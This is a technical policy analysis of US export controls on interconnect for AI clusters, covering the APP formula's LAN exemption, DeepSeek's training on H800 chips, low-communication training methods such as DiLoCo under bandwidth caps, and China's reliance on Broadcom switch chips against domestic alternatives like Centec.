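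Under the earlier rules, exporters did not add up the ratings of processors joined only by a local area network (LAN), the ordinary kind of network that connects computers in a building. A thousand servers on a LAN had the same rating as one server, even if they all worked on the same problem.

### Why officials exempted ordinary networks

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced CTP with a simpler measure, adjusted peak performance (APP). An exporter adds up how many 64-bit additions and multiplications the processors can do per second, then multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, or by 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. Note 5 to the formula kept the exemption for LANs. Note 6 required exporters to add up the performance of processors that worked together through specially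 designed hardware.

That left open which networks were LANs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), drafted by a committee of industry and government experts, listed networks by name. Exporters had to add up the performance of servers joined by proprietary high-performance networks, such as SGI's NUMAlink and IBM's HPS, but not of those joined by Ethernet, InfiniBand or several other industry-standard networks.

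The guide's worked examples show how much a system's rating depended on this distinction. A cluster of servers on an Ethernet switch, with four AMD processor cores in each server, rates 0.00624 weighted teraflops, less than a hundredth of the limit, however many servers it has. The Cray XT3, a supercomputer that connected equally fast AMD cores through its own three-dimensional torus, rates 6.39 weighted teraflops with 4,096 cores, more than eight times the limit. An Ethernet cluster with 4,096 of the same cores would still rate 0.00624. The Cray's network was much better than Ethernet, but by less than the roughly thousandfold difference in ratings.

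The reasons officials gave for the new measure also explain the exemption. They thought clusters of off-the-shelf servers, which they called "commodity clusters", were less important to national security than vector supercomputers, which performed better on some important applications. They also doubted that they could control the clusters. In 2004 the Departments of Defense and Energy had reviewed the rules, looked for a class of computers that the government could realistically restrict, and settled on expensive proprietary machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's commodity clusters on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers as evidence that such computing power was already available abroad.

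The government also considered measures that would have taken more account of interconnect bandwidth. It rejected them, along with other alternatives such as counting processors, because they raised problems of definition or required manufacturers to disclose even more proprietary data. By then few exports were at stake. BIS expected the change to reduce licence applications for high-performance computers by about 90 percent, or six applications over six months.

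One provision did treat interconnect as sensitive in its own right. The 2006 rule let exporters send certain computers, with their interconnect equipment, to many countries without a licence, but the exception did not cover 4A003.g equipment shipped on its own. The apparent concern was that a buyer could use such equipment to combine several permitted computers into a machine above the limit. Buyers could do much the same with Ethernet and InfiniBand clusters, which the formula did not count.

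### What the exemption implies for AI clusters

Most AI clusters run on Ethernet or InfiniBand, so under the 2006 guidance a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have the same APP as one of its servers. Nvidia's NVLink racks and Google's TPU pods use proprietary links, as the Cray did, so exporters would probably have to add up the performance of their processors. Even without the exemption, APP is a poor measure of AI clusters, because it counts only 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. An accelerator that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, and so does any number of them together.

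The exemption applies to the rating of computers, not the classification of switches, so it does not automatically free an InfiniBand switch from 4A003.g. But that entry, which used to cover equipment for "external interconnection", now covers equipment specially designed to aggregate the performance of computers. If BIS does not aggregate the servers in an InfiniBand cluster, a manufacturer can argue that the switch between them does not aggregate performance as 4A003.g means it.

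A more recent statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes it less likely that BIS currently requires a licence for ordinary AI switches under 4A003.g. In 2023 a company asked how to classify a component for a router or switch that exceeded the new thresholds for AI chips. BIS (2023) replied that it "would not classify a router or switch in Category 4", the category that contains 4A003.g. This doesn't settle the matter, because the reply was about telecommunications equipment and the AI chip rules and did not mention 4A003.g or InfiniBand.

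BIS now considers ordinary networks when it assesses what a buyer is building. In the same document, it said that a supercomputer typically has thousands of cores in one place, joined by a high-speed interconnect "such as Infiniband or Ethernet". Computers connected over long distances through the internet do not count as a supercomputer. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers goes further by counting the chips at linked sites together.

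In 2006 a Chinese cluster builder could buy both the processors and the network on the open market, so controlling either would have achieved little. Today the United States restricts the best accelerators, and a few American companies design most of the fastest switch chips. The conclusion that commodity clusters were uncontrollable therefore doesn't necessarily apply to AI clusters. Ethernet would still be difficult to control in practice, because people use the same switches for other networking.

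### The 600-gigabyte threshold

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its first controls aimed specifically at advanced AI chips. Under the new entry, 3A090, a chip originally needed a licence for China only if it met two thresholds. The first was an arithmetic speed of 4,800 on a measure similar to today's total processing performance (TPP). The second was for interconnect, which ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives as a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second over all the chip's inputs and outputs, counting both directions but not traffic to volatile memory.

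The test applied to the chip's own connections, not to the network outside it. It was not aimed at switch chips either, although a 51.2-terabit switch chip, the fastest on sale at the time, moves 12,800 gigabytes per second counting both directions, more than 20 times the threshold. Switch chips do hardly any arithmetic, and BIS later confirmed that it had not meant the controls to cover telecommunications equipment. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* notes that the same rule introduced the 150-gigabyte threshold in the lightly controlled entry 3A991.p.

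A chip was restricted only if it met both tests, so Nvidia could sell one without slowing its AI arithmetic, provided its links were slow enough. The A100 had 600 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, and the A800, which Nvidia introduced for China in November 2022, had 400. The H100 had 900, and its version for China, the H800, also had 400. Nvidia had to keep NVLink well below 600 because the threshold counted every connection, and the H800's link to the server's main processor adds about 128, for a total of around 528.

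The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the transfer rate from 3A090 in October 2023, with effect from November 17. It explained that it had learned, from public reporting, comments on the rule and intelligence, that some chips outside the control offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It did not name the chips in that explanation, but the description fits the A800 and H800. Both exceed a TPP of 4,800, so both needed a licence once arithmetic speed alone was enough. (In the same document BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer rate, but the new thresholds do not include one.)

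BIS also worried that buyers would combine many weaker chips into a machine as powerful as one built from restricted chips. Connecting those chips takes a network, so BIS could have restricted switches and adapters. Instead, it added a threshold for performance density, which extended the control to some of the weaker chips.

The old transfer rate test did not cover some gaming chips that do arithmetic about as fast as data center chips but lack fast links to one another. Without that test, BIS had to distinguish gaming chips from data center chips by how a company designs or markets them. It exempted chips not meant for data centers if their TPP was below 4,800, and created a licence exception for faster ones, with advance notice required for sales to China. Marketing is easier to change than a chip's links, so the old test may have been a good way to identify data center chips, even though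 it was a poor way to limit them.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on the slower chips

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for its V3 model, which it released in December 2024. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by the company's engineers, describes the system. The table compares the H800 cluster with one built from unrestricted H100s.

| Part of the cluster | With H100s | With DeepSeek's H800s |
|---|---|---|
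| Arithmetic for AI training | full speed | full speed |
| 64-bit arithmetic | full speed | reduced |
| NVLink per GPU, both directions | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| InfiniBand adapter per GPU | 400 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
| InfiniBand switches | 64 ports of 400 Gb/s | 64 ports of 400 Gb/s |

Only the NVLink cut mattered for training. The 2022 rule slowed the links inside each server but left the links between servers at full speed. Each of DeepSeek's servers had eight GPUs and eight ConnectX-7 adapters, one per GPU, which is also the usual arrangement for H100s. DeepSeek's engineers describe these adapters as a way to make up for the slower NVLink.

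DeepSeek's network had eight planes, and each of the eight GPUs in a server was on a different plane. Connecting 2,048 GPUs this way takes as few as 96 switches, by the fat-tree formula. The same two-layer design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but DeepSeek deployed only a little over 2,000, which its engineers attribute to policy and regulatory constraints. They do not say which constraints, but DeepSeek was evidently short of GPUs rather than ways to connect them.

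The engineers changed both the software and the model to suit the hardware:

- **No tensor parallelism in training.** Tensor parallelism puts the heaviest load on NVLink, so DeepSeek did without it. It still used the technique selectively for inference.
- **Overlapping work.** A scheduling method called DualPipe lets a GPU calculate on one part of a batch while it sends and receives data for another. It also reduces the time that GPUs wait for one another.
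- **Limited routing.** V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small subnetworks, called experts, and each token (a piece of text) goes through only a few of them. DeepSeek restricted which experts a token could use, so that its data went to fewer servers.
- **Smaller numbers.** The GPUs sent tokens to the experts in 8-bit form, which halved that traffic compared with 16-bit numbers. The results came back in 16-bit form, for accuracy.

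Each layer has 256 experts that the model can choose from, and in the engineers' example these are spread over eight servers, 32 to a server. Each token goes to eight experts. If these were on eight different servers, the token's data would have to cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek's limited routing allows at most four servers per token. The data crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then copies it to the right GPUs inside, so the worst case is four crossings.

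Of the four changes, only the decision to avoid tensor parallelism responded directly to the slower NVLink. The other three dealt with InfiniBand traffic, which the rule had not restricted. Limited routing and 8-bit numbers reduced that traffic, and DualPipe hid most of the time it took. Even after the cut, NVLink carried 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, four times as much as an InfiniBand adapter. With H100s the ratio would have been nine to one, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to limit its use of InfiniBand with those chips too.

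The workarounds used up to 20 of each H800's processing blocks for communication during training instead of calculation. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 gives the total as 132, so this was about 15 percent of the chip. Much of that work was forwarding data between InfiniBand and NVLink, which an H100 cluster with the same software would also have to do. GPUs also spent about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step waiting for others in the pipeline.

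The cluster reached 39 to 44 percent of the chips' peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, depending on how one counts part of the calculation. This somewhat overstates how fully the chips were used, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster. The cluster trained on about 273 billion tokens per day, so the 14.8 trillion tokens in the technical report would take about 54 days.

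DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how much performance it lost to the slower NVLink. Its engineers call the reduction in NVLink speed significant. The result still supports BIS's 2023 judgment that chips with slower links could train models nearly as well. But this is only one case, and a favorable one, because DeepSeek had unusually skilled engineers and could choose a model design that suited its hardware. A developer whose model relied on tensor parallelism would have lost more performance.

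### Why this was not a test of network controls

The H800 case doesn't show that restricting interconnect is ineffective, because the 2022 rule restricted only the links on the chip. DeepSeek coped partly because it had fast adapters and switches. If the United States had withheld those too, the 256 servers would have had no fast way to exchange data, and careful scheduling inside each server would not have solved that problem.

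DeepSeek's figures suggest that slower adapters would have done more damage than slower NVLink did. According to the technical report, exchanging data between experts on different servers took about as long as the calculation itself. DualPipe could run nearly all of that exchange during the calculation, but with little time to spare. With adapters half as fast, the exchange would have taken about twice as long as the calculation, and the GPUs would have waited for data unless DeepSeek changed the model again.

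## How much does AI work slow down when the network is restricted?

A restricted network would make some AI work thousands of times slower and barely affect other work. Training one large model across many machines would slow down the most, because the accelerators exchange gigabytes of data in every step. Answering questions with a trained model would slow down the least, because only text has to enter and leave. Since 2023, researchers have learned to train across slow links with hundreds of times less communication. They divide the accelerators into islands, which are groups with fast links inside and slow links to the outside.

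### Which kinds of parallelism load which network

Developers divide a training job in several ways at once, and some of these methods move far more data than others. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a 72-billion-parameter model on servers with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each. The model has 80 layers and passes 8,192 numbers per token from each layer to the next. In each training step, a server processed about 393,000 tokens in roughly 40 seconds. The table gives estimates, based on these figures, of how much data each GPU would send per step under different methods, at two bytes per number.

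| Method | What the accelerators exchange | Sent per GPU per step | Usual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | partial results, several times per layer | 3,600 GB | scale-up |
| Data parallelism | gradients, once per step | 36 GB | scale-out |
| Pipeline parallelism | each token's numbers, where one group of layers ends and the next begins | 1.6 GB | scale-out |

Under tensor parallelism, the GPUs combine their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. NVLink could carry the resulting 3,600 gigabytes in about 4 seconds, but a 400-gigabit adapter would need 72 seconds, nearly twice as long as the calculation takes.

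Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different accelerators. Each mixture-of-experts layer then exchanges data twice, once to send tokens to their experts and once to return the results. This traffic stays on the scale-up network if the accelerators it connects can hold all the experts. In DeepSeek's cluster they could not, so much of the traffic went over InfiniBand. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, points out that engineers want an even load on all experts, but researchers often get better models by letting experts specialize.

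Pipeline parallelism needs the least bandwidth. As models grow, its network traffic shrinks relative to the computation, because traffic rises in proportion to the model's width while computation rises with the square of the width, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Some developers also split a single long text among accelerators, which is called context parallelism. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports a test with an 800-million-parameter model and texts of 132,000 tokens on eight GPUs. Training was more than 20 times slower over 300-megabit links than over 100-gigabit links. Compressing the exchanged data made training over the slower links almost as fast as over the faster ones, with no loss of quality, but a model this small is weak evidence about large ones.

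### How long an all-reduce takes

In a ring all-reduce, N devices each hold K bytes of gradients and send data only to the next device in the ring. Each device divides its gradients into N equal pieces. In the first phase, every device sends one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own version of that piece and passes the sum on. After N − 1 rounds, each device holds the finished sum for one piece. In the second phase, the devices pass the finished pieces around the ring, which takes another N − 1 rounds. Each device has then sent 2(N − 1) pieces of K/N bytes. Dividing that amount by the bandwidth, B bytes per second in each direction, gives IMEC's formula for the transfer time:

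T = 2K(N − 1)/(N × B) ≈ 2K/B.

A model with 70 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient has 140 gigabytes of gradients. If eight devices share each copy of the model, each device handles 17.5 gigabytes. To sum these gradients with those of its counterparts in the other copies, each device sends about twice that much, or 35 gigabytes, per step. At 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, this takes 0.7 seconds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests an illustrative cap of 1 megabit (125,000 bytes) per second on links between groups of 128 chips. At that speed, sending 35 gigabytes takes 280,000 seconds, or more than three days.

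If the devices synchronize only once every 500 steps, the average communication time at that speed falls to 560 seconds per step. Compressing the data a hundredfold as well cuts it to 5.6 seconds. The table shows this average at several speeds. The slowdown in brackets assumes 40 seconds of computation per step, as on the Covenant-72B servers.

| Link speed per device | Synchronize every step | Every 500 steps | Every 500 steps, compressed 100-fold |
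|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 0.7 s (1.02×) | under 0.01 s | under 0.01 s |
| 10 Gb/s | 28 s (1.7×) | 0.06 s | under 0.01 s |
| 1 Gb/s | 280 s (8×) | 0.6 s (1.01×) | 0.01 s |
| 100 Mb/s | 2,800 s (71×) | 5.6 s (1.14×) | 0.06 s |
| 1 Mb/s | 280,000 s (7,000×) | 560 s (15×) | 5.6 s (1.14×) |

These figures assume that devices never calculate and communicate at the same time, which overstates the slowdown, since good software overlaps the two. They also leave out latency, lost packets and all traffic except gradients, which understates it. Each device is assumed to have its own link, and if all eight shared one, the times would be eight times as long. The averages also don't show how long the pauses are. At 1 megabit per second without compression, the devices would calculate for five and a half hours and then wait for more than three days. The last two columns show only time, but synchronizing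 less often can also make the model worse.

Epoch AI applies the same formula to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with four-byte gradients sent over a home internet connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. Each update would take about eight days, so the full training run of about 235,000 updates would take 5,000 years.

### Training with little communication

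The best-known method for synchronizing less often is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. All islands start with the same parameters. Each trains on its own data for a set number of steps, up to 500 in the first experiments, without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones and sends the difference. A second optimizer averages these differences and uses the result as a gradient to update the shared parameters. It also carries over part of the previous updates, a technique called momentum, which works much better than plain averaging. The islands then start again from the updated parameters.

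Each island's copy of the model drifts from the others between synchronizations, so the result differs from that of ordinary training. In early tests reviewed by Scher and Thiergart, a 150-million-parameter model did about as well with 500 steps between synchronizations as with ordinary training, but a 1.1-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 125 steps and worse still with 500. Drift also increases with the number of islands. Epoch AI calculates from a Google study that going from one island to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 islands gives a factor of six.

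Developers also compress what the islands send. They can use fewer bits per number (quantization) or send only the largest changes (sparsification). With error feedback, each island records what it left out and adds it to later updates.

The most careful comparison with ordinary training is *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google. In this version of DiLoCo, a central program collects updates from whichever islands are ready, so a failure on one island does not stop the rest. With eight islands, models of up to 9 billion parameters matched data-parallel training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 percent on text tests, compared with 70.1 percent for ordinary training. With 16 islands, a smaller model did slightly worse. Compressing the updates from 16 bits to 4 raised the error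 by 0.09 percent, but 2 bits raised it by 32 percent and 1 bit by 83 percent.

The Google team notes that Acker, Becker and colleagues got worse models from their variant of DiLoCo than from data-parallel training (*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, 2025). DiLoCo evidently needs careful tuning, and the public evidence that it exactly matches ordinary training comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

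Other groups have tried larger models on slower networks. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combined infrequent updates with pipeline parallelism and compression in *DiLoCoX*. The table compares their system with Google's experiment and two training runs over the internet.

| Model | Year | Network | Communication method | Quality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters | 2024 | internet, up to 14 servers | every 100 steps, 8-bit numbers | similar to a model trained with similar computation | 82% of time spent computing |
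| DiLoCoX, 107 billion | 2025 | 1 Gb/s | delayed updates, adaptive compression | "negligible" loss | 357 times as fast as plain all-reduce |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 9 billion | 2026 | Google's data center network | each part of the model every 24 steps | equal to data-parallel training | about 100 times less bandwidth |
| Covenant-72B, 72 billion | 2026 | 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up | every 30 steps, 146-fold compression | competitive with older models of similar size | 94.5% of time spent computing |

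Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that slow links can support serious training. Up to 20 servers took part at a time, each computing for 20 minutes and then exchanging updates for 70 seconds. Each server sent only one in 64 of the numbers in its update, using 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position. This is heavier compression than the 2-bit compression that failed in Google's test, and it probably worked because of error feedback.

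The quoted link speeds may apply to each GPU rather than each server. At 14 bits for every 64th parameter, one update for the whole model is about 2 gigabytes, and each server had to download the updates of up to 19 others. This would take eight to ten minutes over a single link of 500 megabits per second. The reported 70 seconds would fit if each of a server's eight GPUs had its own 500 megabits per second, for a total of about 4 gigabits per second.

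The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, against 65.6 for Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B. It did worse on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, scoring 80.6 against 84.3. Llama 2 trained on nearly twice as many tokens and the two models used different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the network, though it does rule out a large penalty.

Researchers continue to loosen the remaining requirements. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronization of all islands with approximate mixing and reports quality that ranges from comparable to nearly identical. *Agora* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers ran both pipeline and data parallelism over the internet.

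Even so, the largest runs over the internet remain small. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. Epoch AI put the largest earlier runs at up to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what the leading models of 2025 needed. It expects decentralized developers to remain behind for the rest of the decade, mainly because they cannot gather enough accelerators, and does not expect bandwidth to stop them. A government with its own accelerators and fiber but poor switches would be better placed than these volunteers, because it could build fewer and larger islands.

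### What fast networks are worth to leading developers

Companies would not spend billions of dollars on switches and transceivers if slow links worked as well as fast ones. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* cites a slowdown of up to 43 percent when a training job uses InfiniBand instead of NVLink. SkyPilot sells software that keeps jobs on NVLink, so it benefits from a large figure, but the tensor-parallel traffic estimated above makes one plausible. PyTorch, an open-source software project, reports training a DeepSeek-V3 model up to 41 percent faster on 256 GPUs after combining lower-precision arithmetic with a faster method of exchanging data between experts. The result shows that better communication software helps, but not how much of the gain came from it.

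Gradient traffic alone does not explain how much developers spend on networks. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with groups of 128 H100 GPUs, each group holding one copy of the model, and each training step took 6.2 seconds. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, at that pace, each group had to send and receive 131 gigabytes of gradients per second. That is about 8 gigabits per second for each GPU, or 16 if the gradients are exchanged in a ring, a small fraction of a 400-gigabit adapter's capacity. A cap of 100 gigabits per second would therefore hardly slow the training of a model like Llama 3.1 if gradients were the only traffic and the developer overlapped them with the calculation. Mixture-of-experts models would slow down under a much looser cap, since DeepSeek, with 400-gigabit adapters, could only just overlap the traffic between experts with the calculation.

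Skilled engineers can work around some network limits. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in Europe. Interconnect bottlenecks had previously made such a run seem infeasible.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that even with the best technology of its time, a three-month training run could not efficiently exceed 2 × 10²⁸ operations, because moving data would take longer than calculating. A slower network would lower that limit.

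Leading companies also have their own reasons to reduce communication. Power and cooling limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators beyond single data centers (Shilov, 2026). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Chip failures are another reason. In Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight independent islands of chips did useful work 88 percent of the time. Ordinary data-parallel training did useful work 27 percent of the time, or 58 percent with software that lets the job continue without the failed chips.

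*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats large companies with several data centers separately from volunteers on the internet. The companies have dedicated fiber and large groups of closely connected chips, but they can use the same algorithms as the volunteers. Methods that would help a developer evade a network limit will therefore keep improving even if nobody is trying to evade one.

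### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use after initial training to teach models to reason and act, suits islands better than initial training does. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to favor the higher-scoring attempts. Generating the attempts takes more GPU time than adjusting the parameters, and machines can generate them without exchanging gradients.

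The machines that generate attempts for training need updated copies of the model. In the asynchronous method that Epoch AI describes, they can use parameters that are a few steps old, often two to five, and keep working while the next version arrives. Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines took part over the internet, and generating attempts used four times as much computing power as training.

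In reinforcement learning across islands, sending out a new model takes far more data than sending back an attempt. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is only about 20 kilobytes, while a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Downloading the model takes under nine minutes at 1 gigabit per second but six days at 1 megabit per second. With a new version only every six days, the machines would usually be far more than five steps behind. A very tight cap could therefore hinder this kind of training, unless developers sent compressed changes instead of whole models. Without such a cap, an ordinary internet connection would be enough.

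The machines that adjust the parameters still need fast links to one another. Prime Intellect ran the larger successor model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, so nobody has shown that the distributed method works as well for frontier models.

### Inference and groups of agents

The network between islands hardly matters for inference. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 GPUs running the Llama 405-billion-parameter model could read about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second. Training the same model on the same GPUs requires 131 gigabytes per second for gradients, about 1.5 million times as much. The inference figure is extrapolated from tests on 16 GPUs and covers only text; images and video need more bandwidth.

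Inference can still need a fast network within an island. A large model may not fit in one accelerator's memory, and SkyPilot argues that serving such models also requires fast links between servers. But the island can be small. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of one server with eight B200 GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) describes how to run what it calls frontier-class models on eight of its small DGX Spark desktop computers.

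A cap would rule out some ways of organizing inference. Operators sometimes read a prompt on one server and write the answer on another, which requires moving the model's stored intermediate results between them. For a model built like Covenant-72B, a 10,000-token prompt produces about 3.3 gigabytes of these results, which would take seven hours to move at 1 megabit per second. The operator can avoid this delay by doing both steps on one island, though this is somewhat less efficient.

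Groups of AI agents mostly exchange text too. A 1-megabit link can carry nearly 60,000 tokens per second at 17 bits each, more than the 128 GPUs in the example above would read. Thousands of agents on separate islands could therefore divide up a project and report to one another even under the strictest cap. They would have trouble with large files, since a gigabyte of software or data would take more than two hours to arrive.

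### What a limit would hinder

The table compares two limits on an eight-GPU island that shares one link to the outside. It assumes a model with 70 billion parameters.

| Activity | 1 Gb/s | 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training across islands | about 57 times slower | about 56,000 times slower |
| Low-communication training across islands | up to about 1.3 times slower | 2 to 260 times slower |
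| Sending a new model to an island for reinforcement learning | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| Inference with text | almost unaffected | almost unaffected, but a new model takes 13 days to load |
| Agents exchanging text | almost unaffected | almost unaffected |
| Any work within one island | unaffected | unaffected |

The range for low-communication training at 1 megabit per second is wide because the result depends on which methods can be combined. The high figure uses Covenant-72B's settings, under which uploading one update would take more than four hours and downloading the others would take days. The low figure assumes 500 steps between updates and hundredfold compression, a combination that nobody has demonstrated on a model of this size. A limit of 1 gigabit per second would stop ordinary training across islands but would leave a developer with good alternatives. A regulator would have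 to set the limit far below the speed of many home connections to hinder those alternatives too.

The other large gap is work within one island. An island of 128 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed could perform about 4 × 10²³ operations in 100 days, almost as many as Covenant-72B took. Stanford's Marin project is training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters on 11 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The run began in August 2026, and the project expected it to take about three months and 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than five times as many as Covenant-72B. Connecting those 792 GPUs takes only about 40 switches with 64 ports each by the fat-tree formula, so a limit would have to apply to quite small clusters to prevent a run of that size.

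## Could China build large clusters without American network equipment?

China could probably build clusters of many thousands of accelerators with its own switches, adapters and optical links, and Huawei already does. Most other Chinese data centers still seem to depend on Broadcom's switch chips. The fastest chip that Centec, a Chinese competitor, supplies in volume has a quarter of the capacity of Broadcom's fastest. Using it would raise the cost of a cluster of 8,192 accelerators by roughly 5 percent, according to the estimates below. Making enough of these chips would be harder, because TSMC has stopped taking many advanced orders from Chinese designers, and China's own factories need their advanced capacity for accelerators.

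### How much China relies on Broadcom

The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that SASAC, the agency that oversees China's state-owned companies, had surveyed the use of Broadcom switches in their data centers over the summer. According to Reuters' summary, *China surveys Broadcom switch use in state data centers, FT reports* (2026), Broadcom could account for as much as 90 percent of the switches in use, and SASAC might informally tell state data centers to use fewer Broadcom switches. Nvidia's products were already barred from those sites. Reuters could not verify the report.

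The 90 percent figure is best read as an upper limit. According to the China Galaxy note carried by 金融界, domestic brands dominate China's switch market. This can be consistent with a high Broadcom share, because brands such as H3C and Ruijie use Broadcom chips in their switches. But Huawei is also a major supplier and mostly uses its own chips, so Broadcom is unlikely to have a 90 percent share of every kind of switch. The figure may cover only the faster switches or only some of the sites.

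It is unclear whether SASAC issued the guidance, which might never be published because it would be informal. Chinese companies have had other reasons to buy domestic equipment since then. After the November rule on overseas data centers, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began to move part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). Tencent was considering moving as much as half. A company that replaces Nvidia servers with Chinese ones no longer needs NVLink switches and has less reason to buy Nvidia's adapters.

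### Centec and its competitors

Centec, based in Suzhou, is the best-documented Chinese designer of switch chips. In November 2026 it told investors that customers had begun to use its 12.8- and 25.6-terabit chips in volume, according to 东方财富网's *盛科通信：12.8T/25.6T产品已在客户处进入量产应用阶段* (2026). The customers had needed more than a year to design products around the chips.

According to China Galaxy, Chinese switch chips are made on a 7-nanometer process and are two generations behind Broadcom's. With a new generation every two years, that would be a four-year gap. But Broadcom began shipping Tomahawk 4, a 25.6-terabit chip made on a 7-nanometer process, at the end of 2019. Measured by when customers could use the chips, the gap is closer to six years.

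Centec has also shown a prototype of a faster chip. The 51.2-terabit chip, exhibited in July 2026, has the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip, a design called co-packaged optics, according to 中财网's *盛科通信5.75亿大单落地 51.2T芯片与超节点双重爆发* (2026). A month later, an investor asked about 51.2 terabits, and the chairman said only that the company was working on its next generation, Securities Times reported. Brokers expect that generation to enter mass production after 2027, according to 中财网's *盛科通信高端芯片量产在即 AI算力网络国产替代加速* (2026). Broadcom launched a 51.2-terabit chip in 2022.

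Centec is small for the job. According to its prospectus for a share sale (2026), it had revenue of 1.15 billion yuan (about $160 million) in 2025 and lost 150 million yuan. It hopes to raise up to 4.8 billion yuan and spend 3.2 billion of that on the next high-performance chip, but regulators have not yet approved the sale. Centec also acknowledges in the prospectus that foreign companies still dominate the market for high-end switch chips.

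Connecting a million accelerators at 400 gigabits each would take about 78,000 of Centec's 25.6-terabit chips in a three-layer fat tree. Centec's entire 2025 revenue equals about $2,100 for each of those chips, and much of that revenue came from slower products. Growth has since picked up, with revenue in the first nine months of 2026 up 37 percent from a year earlier. In August, Centec signed a contract worth more than 575 million yuan with a distributor that one of its major shareholders controls.

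Forecasts of this growth are nearly useless because they differ so widely. In mid-August, 中财网 summarized brokers' estimates that put Centec's 2028 revenue at 10.2 billion yuan. Nine days later, 中财网's *盛科通信高端交换芯片放量 AI超节点加速落地* (2026) put it at 1.3 billion at most. The second article also reports that Alibaba has installed Centec's fastest chips in bulk, which would be an important endorsement, but it dates Centec's latest half-year results to 2024, so its details need confirmation.

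Huawei may be ahead of Centec. It sells a switch with a total capacity of 51.2 terabits per second, but it publishes little about the chips inside its switches and sells finished equipment, not chips. ZTE, China's other large telecommunications manufacturer, has presented a switch chip called Lingyun for connecting accelerators. Neither company's announcements show how many fast chips it can make.

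Broadcom also supplies equipment makers with programming tools and reference designs, which China Galaxy expects to take longer to replace than the hardware. Large cloud companies should find replacing them easier than state companies will, because many run SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches that works with chips from several designers, including Centec.

### Who would manufacture the chips

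BIS put Centec on the Entity List in March 2023. Centec warns in its prospectus that some of its suppliers would be hard or costly to replace and that further American measures could disrupt production. Relying on TSMC was already risky for a Chinese chip designer, and it became much harder in November 2026.

When the new BIS rule took effect on November 19, TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer had an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, but without advanced packaging. TSMC also checks orders that come through foreign subsidiaries and intermediaries.

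These reports do not mention switch chips, but the rule is broad enough to cover them. It removed an exemption for chips designed for purposes other than AI, according to *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that Samsung paused some shipments too. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) explains that the rule also threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars.

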